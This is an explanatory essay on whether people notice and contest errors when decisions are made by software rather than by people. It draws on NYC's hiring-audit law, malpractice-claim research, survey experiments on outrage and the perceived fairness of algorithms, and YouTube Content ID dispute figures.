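# Who notices and contests errors when a decision is routed through AI

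## How an error becomes a complaint

Many kinds of organisation now use software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that staff then approve. Welfare agencies use it to calculate benefits and look for fraud, employers use it to screen job applicants, and online platforms use it to remove uploads. Chatbots give answers that people act on. Some of these systems apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote, while others use machine learning to derive rules from past data. All of them make mistakes, as did the officials and clerks who did the work before. The person a decision is about, the *decision subject*, can often contest it by complaint, dispute, appeal or lawsuit.

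Operators and regulators also treat these challenges as a signal that a deployed system is going wrong. A low number of complaints is evidence of few errors only if a steady share of errors leads to complaints. That share may be small, and it may change when an organisation replaces human decisions with automated ones.

New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers who screen candidates with automated tools must commission an independent audit every year, post a summary and notify the candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, and it received very few. The New York State Comptroller's office then examined the department's work up to June 2025, partly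 by placing test calls to the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of those calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer who had allegedly broken the law.

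The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. These problems concern the duty to audit and publish, so the number of applicants the tools wrongly rejected remains unknown. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted most of the recommendations but declined the one to find out why so few people complained.

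### Naming, blaming, claiming

The standard account of how a grievance reaches an official comes from Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980). In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, they objected that sociologists of law studied courts and case files and neglected everything that happens earlier. They divided that earlier period into three steps.

*Naming* means recognising an experience as an injury. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation long took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they stopped accepting this as normal. *Blaming* turns the injury into a grievance. The worker holds the employer or the manufacturer at fault and believes something might be done about it. *Claiming* means taking the grievance to the party held at fault and asking for a remedy. If that party refuses,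 or stalls for long enough, there is a dispute.

Most potential complaints are lost early, on this account. People do not see the experience as an injury, or they see it as one but blame nobody, or they grumble to friends but not to the party responsible. Felstiner and his co-authors suggested that naming, or recognizing the injury, may be the critical step, but admitted that it is hard to study. Suppose that 30% of a group exposed to radiation will develop cancer and only 10% know that they are sick. A researcher can compare those who know with the rest only because the 30% figure comes from a source other than the patients' own reports. Asking people about their symptoms does not solve the problem, because the question may make them notice.

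For decisions, the three steps become noticing an error, attributing it to someone, and filing a challenge. The fit is imperfect because errors and injuries differ. People appeal against correct refusals of benefits because the refusals hurt them. A mistaken payment in the claimant's favour doesn't hurt the claimant, and anyone it does hurt is unlikely to complain. Complaints from decision subjects are therefore a poor guide to errors that benefit them, even when the complaints office is good.

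Three questions about automated decisions are easily confused: whether people notice an error, whether they are willing to challenge it, and whether a challenge reaches anyone who can correct the system. A survey may find the public quite willing to appeal automated decisions, but the appeals office can still receive no appeals if claimants cannot tell a wrong refusal from a right one, or if the hotline sends them to the wrong department.

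### The arithmetic of complaints

The same steps fit into a formula:

complaints = N × [e × r + (1 − e) × f]

N is the number of decisions. The error rate, e, is the share of them that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. The reporting probability, r, is the chance that a given error leads to a complaint, and f is the chance that somebody contests a decision that was correct. The whole bracket is the contest rate, the share of decisions that people challenge. The reporting probability is itself a product:

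r = (chance of noticing) × (chance of attributing, once noticed) × (chance of filing, once attributed)

If half of the people affected by an error notice it, half of those who notice hold the agency responsible, and 40% of those go on to file, then r is 10% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). A shorter appeal form does nothing for people who never noticed the error. Felstiner and his co-authors argued that legal aid and small claims courts help only people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it. They warned that if education and money also shape those earlier steps, such reforms may widen the inequality they were meant to reduce.

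The table works through an example. All its numbers are invented, and f is zero, so that nobody complains without cause.

| | Human decisions | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions (N) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate (e) | 5% | 8% |
| Wrong decisions | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Reporting probability (r) | 10% | 4% |
| Complaints | 500 | 320 |
| Errors that nobody contests | 4,500 | 7,680 |

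Complaints fall by 36% while errors rise by 60%. The share of errors that lead to complaints, r, can drop this much even if people who hold the agency responsible file as often as before. It is enough that the share of people who notice the error falls from 50% to 25%, and the share of those who then hold the agency responsible falls from 50% to 40%.

Unfounded complaints make the complaint figures even more misleading. If people contest 1% of correct decisions under both arrangements, human decisions draw 950 extra complaints and automated ones 920, for totals of 1,450 and 1,240. If reviewers get every case right, the overturn rate (the share of challenged decisions that they reverse) is 34% for human decisions and 26% for automated ones. A manager looking at these figures would see fewer complaints and a smaller proportion of them justified, and would probably conclude that the software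 was working well.

The operator knows N and can count the complaints. Because many combinations of e, r and f produce the same count, the operator has to get at least some of these three values from outside the complaint file, such as from a check of randomly chosen decisions.

### A measured baseline: negligence in New York hospitals

Outside checks of that kind are rare, and one of the best known examined human errors. As part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) randomly sampled 31,429 patients admitted to New York State hospitals in 1984. Reviewers read the medical records and judged which patients negligent care had injured. The researchers then matched the patients against statewide data on malpractice claims.

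They found 280 patients with negligent injuries, 8 of whom had filed a claim. After weighting to represent the state, the estimated probability of filing a claim was 1.53% (95% confidence interval, 0 to 3.2%). This estimate is based on only eight claims, but even at the top of the interval, about 97 in every 100 negligently injured patients never filed one.

The study also shows how far wrong the obvious shortcut can go. Across the state there were an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims, or 7.6 injuries per claim. Anyone who divided one total by the other would put the reporting probability at about 13%, more than eight times the measured figure. The shortcut fails because most claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not consider negligent. In terms of the formula, the claim rate was 0.13% of hospital stays, and the statewide totals imply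 that e was close to 1%. Multiplying that by r gives about 0.015%, so roughly one claim in eight arose from a negligent injury. Nearly all the rest of the claim rate was f. (This is a rough calculation, since the interval around r is so wide.)

Making a malpractice claim takes much more effort than filling in a complaint form, and record reviewers can misjudge negligence, so the 1.53% figure doesn't transfer reliably to benefit appeals or content removals. But it does show that we can't assume human errors normally come to light. Any comparison with automated decisions has to account for this, because the probability that someone reports a human error may already be very low.

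### Who is in a position to notice

Decision subjects are the obvious candidates, but r can include a report from anybody. Five groups matter in practice:

- Decision subjects know their own circumstances better than anyone, and usually see only one decision.
- Staff who work with the system, such as caseworkers and nurses, see many decisions and often know what the right answer would have been. Whether they speak up is another matter.
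- Outside professionals, among them lawyers, welfare advisers and journalists, can put one client's odd result next to another's. Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed Australian public interest litigators, activists and scholars about this work. One of them called litigation over automated decisions a kind of legal "retrofitting", that is, fitting existing law to systems that are already running.
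- Some of the people harmed never used the system at all. If a chatbot gives a stranger false information about someone, that person has no account with the operator, receives no notice and may never hear of it.
- Auditors choose for themselves which decisions to check. That frees them from dependence on anybody else's noticing, as the Comptroller's review of the 32 companies showed.

### What automation can change

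Automation can make each of the three steps easier or harder. *The Harm That Data Do*, in Scientific American, argues that replacing human discretion with algorithms eliminates corrective feedback from the people affected, which is too strong as a general rule.

A claimant who does not know that software was involved has less reason to suspect a faulty rule or a bad data match. In a 2025 survey of 3,513 UK residents, 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing but only 18% had heard of AI in welfare assessments (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*), though benefit claimants may know more than the general public. People who do suspect an error may not get much further. *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Gules-Guctas, 2023) draws on interviews and court records from disputes over automated benefit decisions in the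 United States. Claimants lacked explanations, struggled to understand the ones they got, and found official hearings useless as a place to ask, which made it hard to establish whether there was an error and what it was.

Yet the same claimants often sensed that something was off, because the automated result clashed with how the agency had treated them before. A sudden cut is easier to notice than a wrong answer to a first application, when there is no earlier decision to compare it with. Software is also more consistent than officials. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) points out that an algorithm makes identical decisions across thousands of cases and so leaves patterns that someone can check. One of its examples is iTutorGroup, whose hiring software filtered out older applicants. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could show this from output data across many applicants,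 whereas a single applicant would have seen only their own rejection. The case ended in a settlement of $365,000.

People may be less likely to blame someone else for an error when there is no official to be angry with. Felstiner and his co-authors drew on psychological research in which people were less likely to voice a grievance if they blamed themselves, and more likely to if they thought someone else had intended the harm. Software has no intentions, and responsibility for it may lie with the agency, the supplier or whoever provided the data, so a claimant may well conclude that she filled in the form wrongly.

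The opposite can happen when people learn that many others have the same problem. Felstiner and his co-authors describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman talked about winning damages from the police over a strip search during a routine traffic citation. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. A faulty rule in a benefits system also leaves many people with similar stories. Gules-Guctas examined 71 court dockets for *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* and concluded that the errors were systemic rather than isolated. Even so, people who share a grievance may not get a shared remedy. In *Naming something collective does not make it so*, Hakkarainen (2021) argues that algorithmic discrimination is a collective harm and that legal procedure fails to deal with it as one.

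A challenge needs evidence to have any prospect of success. *The Automated Administrative State* describes American benefit systems that lack audit trails, the records needed to reconstruct why a computer decided as it did, and warns that people reviewing such decisions tend to defer to the machine. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those with an outcome, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart attributes this gap largely to selection effects, because cases that reach court differ from those that never do. His coding also widens the gap. In doubtful cases, he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims, and people who can do that tend to have better cases anyway.

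AI has made complaints much easier to write. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies offer claimants who cannot afford a lawyer an AI interface that explains decisions, deadlines and the steps of an appeal. Many people already use AI to complain, without waiting for agencies to offer it. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports that Ireland's data protection commissioners now ask complainants to keep their submissions short and to the point.

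The researcher Chris Schmitz has gathered 84 cases of possible "agentic flooding" of public services from 11 jurisdictions. In most of them, submissions were roughly flat until 2022 and have grown faster and faster since. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the work, gives the example of the UK's Housing Ombudsman, where complaints rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. Schmitz does not claim that AI caused the increases, and the formula allows several explanations. Easier drafting raises r when it helps a tenant with a real grievance, and f when it helps one without. Complaints would also have risen if landlords had become worse at repairs.

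## Survey experiments: less outrage, but no less willingness to complain

Complaint figures from real offices depend on both how many errors occur and how readily people challenge them. Experiments can separate the two by holding the error constant. Researchers write a vignette, a short description of a bad decision, in two versions that differ only in whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. They randomly give each reader one version and compare the two groups' answers.

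A large American survey found that people judge an algorithm's bad decisions more harshly than a human's and are at least as willing to challenge them. This seems to conflict with psychologists' finding that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does, which might lead us to expect fewer complaints.

### The algorithmic outrage deficit

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, report eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. They modelled their vignettes on a screening tool that Amazon developed and then scrapped, which had marked down résumés containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Most of the vignettes concern an invented technology company, AeonTech, which gets many applications from women for software engineering jobs and hires almost none of them. An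 external audit has traced this to the first stage of hiring, where each application gets between one and five stars and women systematically get fewer than men. A human resources specialist awards the stars in one version, and a self-learning algorithm in the other.

In Study 2, 770 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they were angry, outraged and disgusted at this. The average was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm. Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers, was 0.42. If the answers followed a bell curve, and we picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the human version would be the more outraged of the two about 62% of the time. Bigman and colleagues call this gap the *algorithmic outrage deficit*. (Readers of the algorithm version were still fairly angry.)

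The researchers attribute the difference in outrage to perceived motive. They argue that people who hear of a wrong ask why the wrongdoer did it, and are less inclined to think that an algorithm dislikes women. They asked the same readers whether the specialist or the algorithm was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women, and did not want to hire them for skilled jobs. The specialist scored 75 and the algorithm 59. When the researchers controlled for these ratings, the difference in outrage disappeared.

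Such an adjustment is weak evidence of cause, so in Study 6 the researchers changed the apparent motive directly. Participants read that either hiring software at Amazon or a Mr Davie had penalised women's résumés. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.85 for Mr Davie and 5.52 for the software (d = 0.28). Other participants also learned who had written the software. Outrage rose to 5.83, almost the same as for Mr Davie, when the supplier was a firm run by men and known for hostility to women. It fell to 4.96 when the supplier was a firm run by women that paid both sexes equally.

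| Study | Respondents analysed | What they rated | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230, US | Prejudiced motive (0–100) | 54 | 72 |
| 2 | 770, US | Outrage at the discrimination (0–100) | 61 | 73 |
| 3 | 458, US | Outrage at the company, after the discrimination (0–100) | 65 | 60 (no significant difference) |
| 4 | 211, US | Blame, anger and punishment for the company (0–100) | 54 | 60 |
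| 5 | 155, Norwegian technology workers | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 6.16 | 6.60 |
| 6 | 783, US and Canada | Outrage at the discrimination (1–7) | 5.52 | 5.85 |
| 8 | 225 men, US and Canada | Company's liability (0–100) | 49 | 67 |

Study 7 is missing from the table because it compared two descriptions of the same algorithm. One group read that the algorithm had formed its own tastes and preferences, much like a person, and the other read that it was a calculating tool. The first group saw more prejudice in it (60 versus 46), as the theory predicts, but outrage averaged 52 in both groups. The researchers suggest that people also forgive a humanlike machine more readily, which would cancel the effect. That may be right, but it means that perceived motive alone does not determine how outraged people are.

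The statistics also need some care, because in Studies 2 and 6 the researchers recruited more people after the first batch of respondents showed no significant difference in outrage. This raises the chance of a false positive, but they had registered the extension in advance, and the results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Five further experiments on race, age and gender discrimination also found the outrage deficit, with d between 0.26 and 0.80. The lowest figure came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the UK population, and is probably the best estimate of the effect in the general public.

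The effect was larger in Study 8. Male respondents read that the rejected women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination, and rated how far the company was legally liable. Ratings averaged 49 for the algorithm and 67 for the specialist (d = 0.61). But the researchers had told respondents that such a claim requires discriminatory intent, and the items they rated were about intent, so people who think software has no motives will give lower scores. American law also allows claims about a practice's unequal effects, which do not depend on intent, but the study did not cover those.

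### Punishment and responsibility

*Algorithmic discrimination causes less desire for moral punishment than human discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports six experiments in China that described discrimination based on gender, education, ethnicity or age and measured how much people wanted to punish it. The first experiment gave a borderline result. In the second, the desire to punish averaged 4.60 for an algorithm and 5.11 for a human (d = 0.38), and the belief that algorithms have less free will mediated the difference. In the last experiment, describing the algorithm as more humanlike raised the desire to punish it from 4.43 to 4.97, still below the 5.52 for a human.

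Wanting to punish somebody is a poor stand-in for wanting a decision changed. A claimant who has lost her benefits mostly wants them back. The closest that Bigman and colleagues came to a demand for correction was in Study 5, where they asked the Norwegian technology workers whether the company should apologise, carry out an internal audit and try to hire more women. The answers did not differ significantly between the algorithm and the human. (With 155 people, the study could have missed a modest difference.)

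*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by officials. They assigned more responsibility when the public body had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside firm had. A public body that buys its software may therefore face less blame than one that writes its own, even though the claimant suffers the same error.

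Better explanations may have little effect on blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people blamed an AI system, its developers and its users just as much whether or not the system could explain its decisions. People blamed designers and users more when they considered the outcome unfair or harmful. An explanation can still help someone prove that a decision was wrong, even if it doesn't change whom they blame.

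### The algorithmic penalty

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from a survey for RAND, an American research organisation. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 5,000 people, with quotas to match the US population. Each respondent read two vignettes in a fixed order, each randomly and separately assigned to have either an AI algorithm or people make the decision.

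The first scenario was about a well-qualified job seeker who sent in a résumé, completed a video interview and did not get the job. Nothing in the text showed that the rejection was a mistake, since employers turn down good candidates for many legitimate reasons. The second was about an unemployed person who met the requirements for unemployment benefits. Either an algorithm or officials at the state agency flagged the application as possible fraud because of patterns in earlier fraud cases, and the agency denied it, so readers knew that this decision was wrong.

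In the job vignette, 65.3% of those who read about an algorithm called the process unfair or somewhat unfair, compared with 23.4% of those who read about human resources staff. In the benefit vignette, the figures were 70.0% for the algorithm and 41.5% for officials, so most people who knew that officials had wrongly refused a claimant still did not call the process unfair. Treyger and colleagues use the term *algorithmic penalty* for this tendency to judge an algorithm more harshly than a human for the same decision. They suggest that people allow humans some mistakes but take an algorithm's mistake as evidence that the whole process is flawed.

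Part of the gap in the benefit case carries over from the first vignette. Among readers whose job vignette had featured an algorithm, 74% called the benefit algorithm unfair, compared with 65% of those who had first read about human recruiters. That 65% is still far above the 40% of readers who objected to the benefit officials after first reading about human recruiters. The groups also differed somewhat in age, sex, education and income, but the penalty for using an algorithm was about the same size for men and women and for most other subgroups.

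The penalty also appears when people see a decision-maker's record case by case. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed participants a series of loan applicants, each with an assessment of their risk of not repaying. The assessments were identical, but some participants believed a statistical model had made them, while others believed a human analyst had. Participants rated the model as less fair than the analyst from the first mistake they saw. For some participants, the researchers also biased the assessments against women. Biased errors were more likely than other errors to widen the gap between ratings of the model and the analyst, and participants rated a biased human about as well as an unbiased algorithm. This is evidence against the idea that people are generally more forgiving when an algorithm discriminates.

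### From thinking a decision unfair to complaining about it

Treyger and colleagues then asked respondents to imagine being the job seeker or the claimant and say how likely they were to take various steps. The published results cover only the respondents who had called the process unfair. The table gives the percentage of them who said they were likely to take each step. Respondents could choose more than one step, so the percentages in each row add up to more than 100.

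| Version read | Number who called it unfair | Complain or appeal | Join a class action | Sue | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job, AI | 1,593 | 48.5 | 48.0* | 24.6 | 56.5 |
| Job, human | 600 | 46.0 | 41.7* | 27.5 | 56.7 |
| Benefit, AI | 1,842 | 87.2* | 61.1* | 43.4 | 23.8* |
| Benefit, human | 983 | 79.8* | 55.8* | 41.0 | 32.6* |

*The difference between AI and human is statistically significant.*

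The researchers conclude that people were slightly more likely to turn to legal remedies against an algorithm, and that there is little sign of algorithms deterring them. The table supports this conclusion, but it leaves out most of the difference between the two versions. Many more people called the algorithm unfair, and they are the ones who might complain. If we assume for now that nobody who considered the process fair would complain, we can find the share of all readers who would by multiplying the percentage who called it unfair by the percentage of that group who would complain.

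| | Job, AI | Job, human | Benefit, AI | Benefit, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of this version | 2,440 | 2,560 | 2,633 | 2,367 |
| Called the process unfair | 65.3% | 23.4% | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Of these, likely to complain or appeal | 48.5% | 46.0% | 87.2% | 79.8% |
| **Share of all readers** | **31.7%** | **10.8%** | **61.0%** | **33.1%** |

In the benefit case, the gap widens from seven percentage points to 28. The algorithm would draw 1.84 times as many complaints as the officials in that case, and nearly three times as many in the job case. Almost all of this difference arises because more people judge its decisions unfair. Among people who judge a decision unfair, the algorithm raises willingness to complain by only 9% in the benefit case (87.2 divided by 79.8) and 5% in the job case.

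The assumption about the remaining readers is certainly too strict. The benefit claimant is entitled to the money, and a sensible person could consider the agency's procedure fair and still appeal. If half of the remaining readers of each version did so, the totals would rise to 76% for the algorithm and 62% for the officials, which would halve the gap. If the same proportion of the remaining readers complained in both versions, the gap would close only when nearly all of them did. It would also close if none of the remaining readers complained about the algorithm and 48% complained about the officials, but there is no obvious reason to expect such a difference.

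The recalculation also avoids selection bias. Random assignment makes the 2,633 readers of one version comparable to the 2,367 readers of the other, but it doesn't make the people who objected in each group comparable. The 42% who objected to the officials may be people who take offence easily, whereas the 70% who objected to the algorithm must include many who don't.

Comparing complaint rates only among people who object can be misleading. Suppose 100 people read each version. In each group, 40 object to any mistake, whoever makes it, and 90% of those would complain. Another 30 object only when an algorithm is at fault, and 60% of those would complain. The other 30 never object. The human version then produces 36 complaints from 40 objectors (90%), and the AI version produces 54 from 70 (77%). The lower rate would suggest that algorithms discourage complaints, even though the AI version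 produced 50% more of them.

In the job case, among those who objected, 24.6% would sue over the algorithm and 27.5% over the recruiters, a difference small enough to be chance. Among all readers, 16% would sue over the algorithm and 6% over the recruiters.

### Why the results differ

Observers and decision subjects may react differently, which would reconcile the findings. Bigman and colleagues note that their respondents were bystanders and that actual victims might respond differently. Their large UK sample gives a hint of this. Men were clearly less outraged at gender discrimination by an algorithm than by a human, but among women, the group discriminated against, the effect was weaker and only marginally significant.

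But this explains less than it seems to, because respondents in the RAND survey judged whether the process was fair before they imagined themselves in the story. They were also bystanders at that point, and they still judged the algorithm more harshly. The change of perspective can explain only their intended actions, which depended mostly on the earlier judgement of fairness.

A more promising difference is what the respondents knew about the cause. In the AeonTech case, an audit has already established that women get lower ratings, so readers are left to wonder about motive, and they are less likely to suspect an algorithm of a bad one. RAND's respondents did not know why the job seeker or the claimant had failed, and they apparently suspected that the algorithm was error-prone. In the benefit case, 72% of those who read about the algorithm agreed that the process may lead to too many incorrect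 decisions, compared with 56% of those who read about officials. For bias against certain groups, the figures were 47% and 44%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Within the job vignette, RAND's results match the psychologists' theory. Among people who called the process unfair, 73% of those who had read about human recruiters thought that it might be biased, compared with 63% of those who had read about an algorithm. The algorithm group was more likely to doubt that the process could pick the best candidate (91% against 80%).

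The results also depend on which reaction the researchers asked about. Mok and colleagues made the bias visible, and participants still rated the algorithm as less fair. But someone may think that software shouldn't screen job applicants and still feel angrier at a sexist manager. Study 3 by Bigman and colleagues captured both reactions by measuring outrage at the company before and after the discrimination came to light. Outrage was initially 24 out of 100 if the company used an algorithm and 11 if it used a specialist. The discrimination then added 41 points for the algorithm and 49 for the specialist. The smaller increase is the outrage deficit, but because outrage started higher with the algorithm, the company that used it ended up no better off. A survey that measures outrage only after the harm records the sum of the two reactions.

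People can complain about a decision that affects them out of disappointment as well as anger at a prejudiced motive, and disappointment does not require a human culprit. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin and colleagues report eleven studies of decisions about the respondents themselves, such as the outcome of an application. People were less pleased with an acceptance from an algorithm than with one from a human, but the difference was smaller for rejections. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explained in Knowledge at Wharton's *How do customers feel about algorithms* that people protect their self-worth by blaming the decision-maker, "no matter who or what made the decision". This reaction does not depend on whether the rejection was a mistake, so it should lead to unfounded complaints as well as justified ones.

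RAND's respondents cared much more about what was at stake than about whether a person or an algorithm had decided. Among those who called the process unfair, about 80 to 87% would contest the benefit refusal, but only 46 to 49% would contest the job rejection. Of those who would do nothing about the job rejection, 84% said the harm was not serious enough when an algorithm had decided, and 88% said so when recruiters had. In the benefit case, only about one in ten gave that reason.

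The same question about reasons bears on the worry that people will not complain when there is no official to blame. Among the objectors who would take no action over the benefit refusal, 15% said it was hard to work out who was to blame when the algorithm made the decision, compared with 27% when officials did. The worry would lead one to expect the reverse. However, the difference was not significant, and the groups were so small that Treyger and colleagues put little trust in these answers. The most one can say is that they don't support the worry.

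The outrage deficit probably matters more for people who have no stake in the decision, such as journalists, campaigners or jurors. Outrage moves them to take up someone else's case, and Bigman and colleagues warn that its absence may weaken collective action against discrimination. Knowing about the technology may not reduce the deficit. Among the Norwegian technology workers, those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI showed a larger deficit, although they would be better placed than most to spot a technical fault. People who imagine being affected don't seem reluctant to act against an algorithm, since RAND's respondents were more willing to join a class action against one than against human decision-makers.

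### Attitudes before and after a bad decision

General opinion polls are a poor guide to how people will react when something goes wrong. In a representative survey of 958 Dutch adults (*Who is the fairest of them all?*), most respondents assumed that AI-driven systems decide more fairly than humans. In Chugunova and Luhan's (2024) online experiment on decisions to redistribute money, *Ruled by robots*, most participants preferred the algorithm as decision-maker. An agency could cite such findings when it introduces a new system and still face many complaints after its first visible mistakes.

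The RAND survey suggests that opinions of algorithms can change quickly. Near the end, respondents said whether humans or algorithms generally make more accurate decisions. Far more chose humans, but the share depended on what they had just read. It was 56% among those whose two vignettes had both featured people, 65% after one vignette about an algorithm, and 78% after two. Reading about unfair human decisions had no comparable effect on people's opinion of humans. These effects may fade within days, and the survey left out the good experiences people also have with software. If they last, people could become more willing to complain about automated decisions as more of them experience a bad one, and complaints would then rise even if the error rate stayed constant.

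Willingness to complain may also depend on whether people think a challenge can succeed. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, described the use of AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions to people in the UK. When the descriptions stressed efficiency, trust in government rose but people felt less in control. When they stressed that AI decisions are hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. People might then complain more because they are alarmed, or less because they see no point, but the experiment measured only attitudes. The 2025 Dutch experiment on public bodies measured responsibility and did not measure complaints either.

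### What people say they would do

All of these results are stated reactions to a story. Saying that one would appeal is easy, while a real appeal takes time, documents and some courage. Over 40% of RAND's respondents who thought the benefit refusal unfair said they would probably file a lawsuit. By comparison, an estimated 1.5% of negligently injured hospital patients in New York filed a claim. Hospital negligence is a different kind of wrong, and many of those patients may never have known of it, but the gap is a reason to ignore the absolute percentages. The comparison between AI and human decisions is more reliable, provided that people exaggerate equally in both versions, which nobody has checked by tracking whether the same respondents file real appeals.

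Readers of the vignettes also know who made the decision, which claimants often don't. A claimant who doesn't know that software was involved can't blame the agency more or less because of it. She would presumably react much as RAND's respondents did to the officials.

Readers of the benefit vignette also know that the applicant met the requirements, just as AeonTech's auditors have already found the discrimination. Because participants are told about the error, these experiments set the chance of noticing it at 100% and measure only the later steps in the reporting probability.

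How much this matters depends on how much automation hides errors. In the recalculated figures for the benefit case, the algorithm's error leads to 1.84 times as many complaints as the officials' error if everyone notices both. The numbers of complaints would be equal if people noticed automated errors only 54% as often as human ones, for example if 50% of claimants recognised an official's mistake and 27% recognised the same mistake by software. If fewer than 27% recognised the software's mistake, it would draw fewer complaints, even though people who notice software errors are more willing to complain.

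## Copyright claims and traffic penalties: automated and manual decisions side by side

Records of real complaints show whether people notice an error and challenge it, which the survey experiments leave out. A fair comparison needs an organisation that makes the same kind of decision both by software and by hand, and counts the challenges to each. YouTube does this with copyright claims. English councils come close with traffic penalties, because wardens write most parking tickets while cameras detect drivers in bus lanes.

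Uploaders dispute automated copyright claims less than half as often as manual ones, but motorists appeal against camera penalties more often than against parking tickets. Other differences between the cases could explain both results, so neither is good evidence of how people react to a machine.

### From a match to a dispute

Content ID is YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in videos. Record labels, film studios and other large rightsholders supply reference files of their works. YouTube makes a digital fingerprint of each file, scans uploads against it, and automatically claims any that match. In over 90% of cases the rightsholder leaves the video up and takes advertising revenue from it, though it can also block the video. Many rightsholders with access to Content ID can also search for videos the software missed and make what YouTube calls manual claims.

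The uploader sees the claim in their list of videos and can open it to find out which content it concerns. They can accept it or challenge it, in steps that YouTube sets out in *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* and *Appeal a Content ID claim*:

1. The uploader disputes the claim. The claimant has 30 days to release it, uphold it or request the removal of the video. If the claimant doesn't reply, the claim expires.
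2. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant has seven days to respond. Uploaders of blocked videos may be able to start here.
3. A claimant who rejects the appeal can file a copyright removal request. If the request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a copyright strike.
4. If the uploader still insists that the claim is wrong, YouTube restores the video and the claimant has to go to court.

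A Content ID claim does not bring a copyright strike, but YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* warns uploaders that disputing one without a valid reason can lead to a removal request, and so to a strike. The claimant decides both the dispute and the appeal, and a neutral judge rules only if the case goes to court.

### How many claims uploaders dispute

YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023 separate automated from manual copyright claims, as do the 2024 figures in *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, an article on the copyright news site TorrentFreak. Multiplying the number of claims by the dispute rate gives the approximate number of disputes.

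| | Automated claims | Manual claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, July to December 2023 | 1,008,498,132 | 3,723,117 |
| Share disputed | 0.42% | 0.97% |
| Disputes (calculated) | about 4.2 million | about 36,000 |
| Claims, 2024 | about 2.2 billion | about 6.9 million |
| Share disputed | 0.54% | 1.13% |
| Disputes (calculated) | about 12 million | about 78,000 |

In both years, YouTube reported that uploaders won more than 65% of the disputes.

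TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest totals but does not separate automated from manual claims. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of 2,502,941,368 claims, or 0.51%. They won 67% of these disputes, and 75% of the appeals they brought after losing one. Only 10,698 claims, about one for every 1,200 disputes, reached the stage where the claimant could continue only by suing, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

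### Why uploaders dispute manual claims more often

YouTube reports that manual copyright claims are more than twice as likely to be disputed as automated ones. It attributes the gap to the accuracy of its automated tools, which it says it has spent years tuning.

If manual claims are wrong more often, we would expect uploaders to win more of their disputes over them, other things being equal. The success rate of over 65% can't show whether they do, because it combines both kinds of claim and manual claims account for less than 1% of disputes. Even if uploaders had won all of the disputes over manual claims, the combined rate would be less than one percentage point higher than if they had won none.

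In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested the accuracy of automated claims by uploading several thousand videos in private mode and comparing Content ID's response with the correct one. Content ID flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. They considered the matching technology advanced. They attributed the wrongful claims to "copyright trolls", and the imbalances in enforcement mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system.

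The 45% is the share of uploads deserving no claim that received one, not the share of all claims that are wrong. Such uploads may be a small part of what Content ID flags in practice. We also can't use the audit to judge whether automated claims are more accurate than manual ones, because the videos were private and no rightsholder could have found them by searching.

Software can identify footage perfectly and still claim it for a company that has no right to it. YouTube gives the example of a news channel that submitted public domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference file. Content ID then made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA, which had produced it. One bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, whereas a person making claims manually would have to repeat the mistake for each one.

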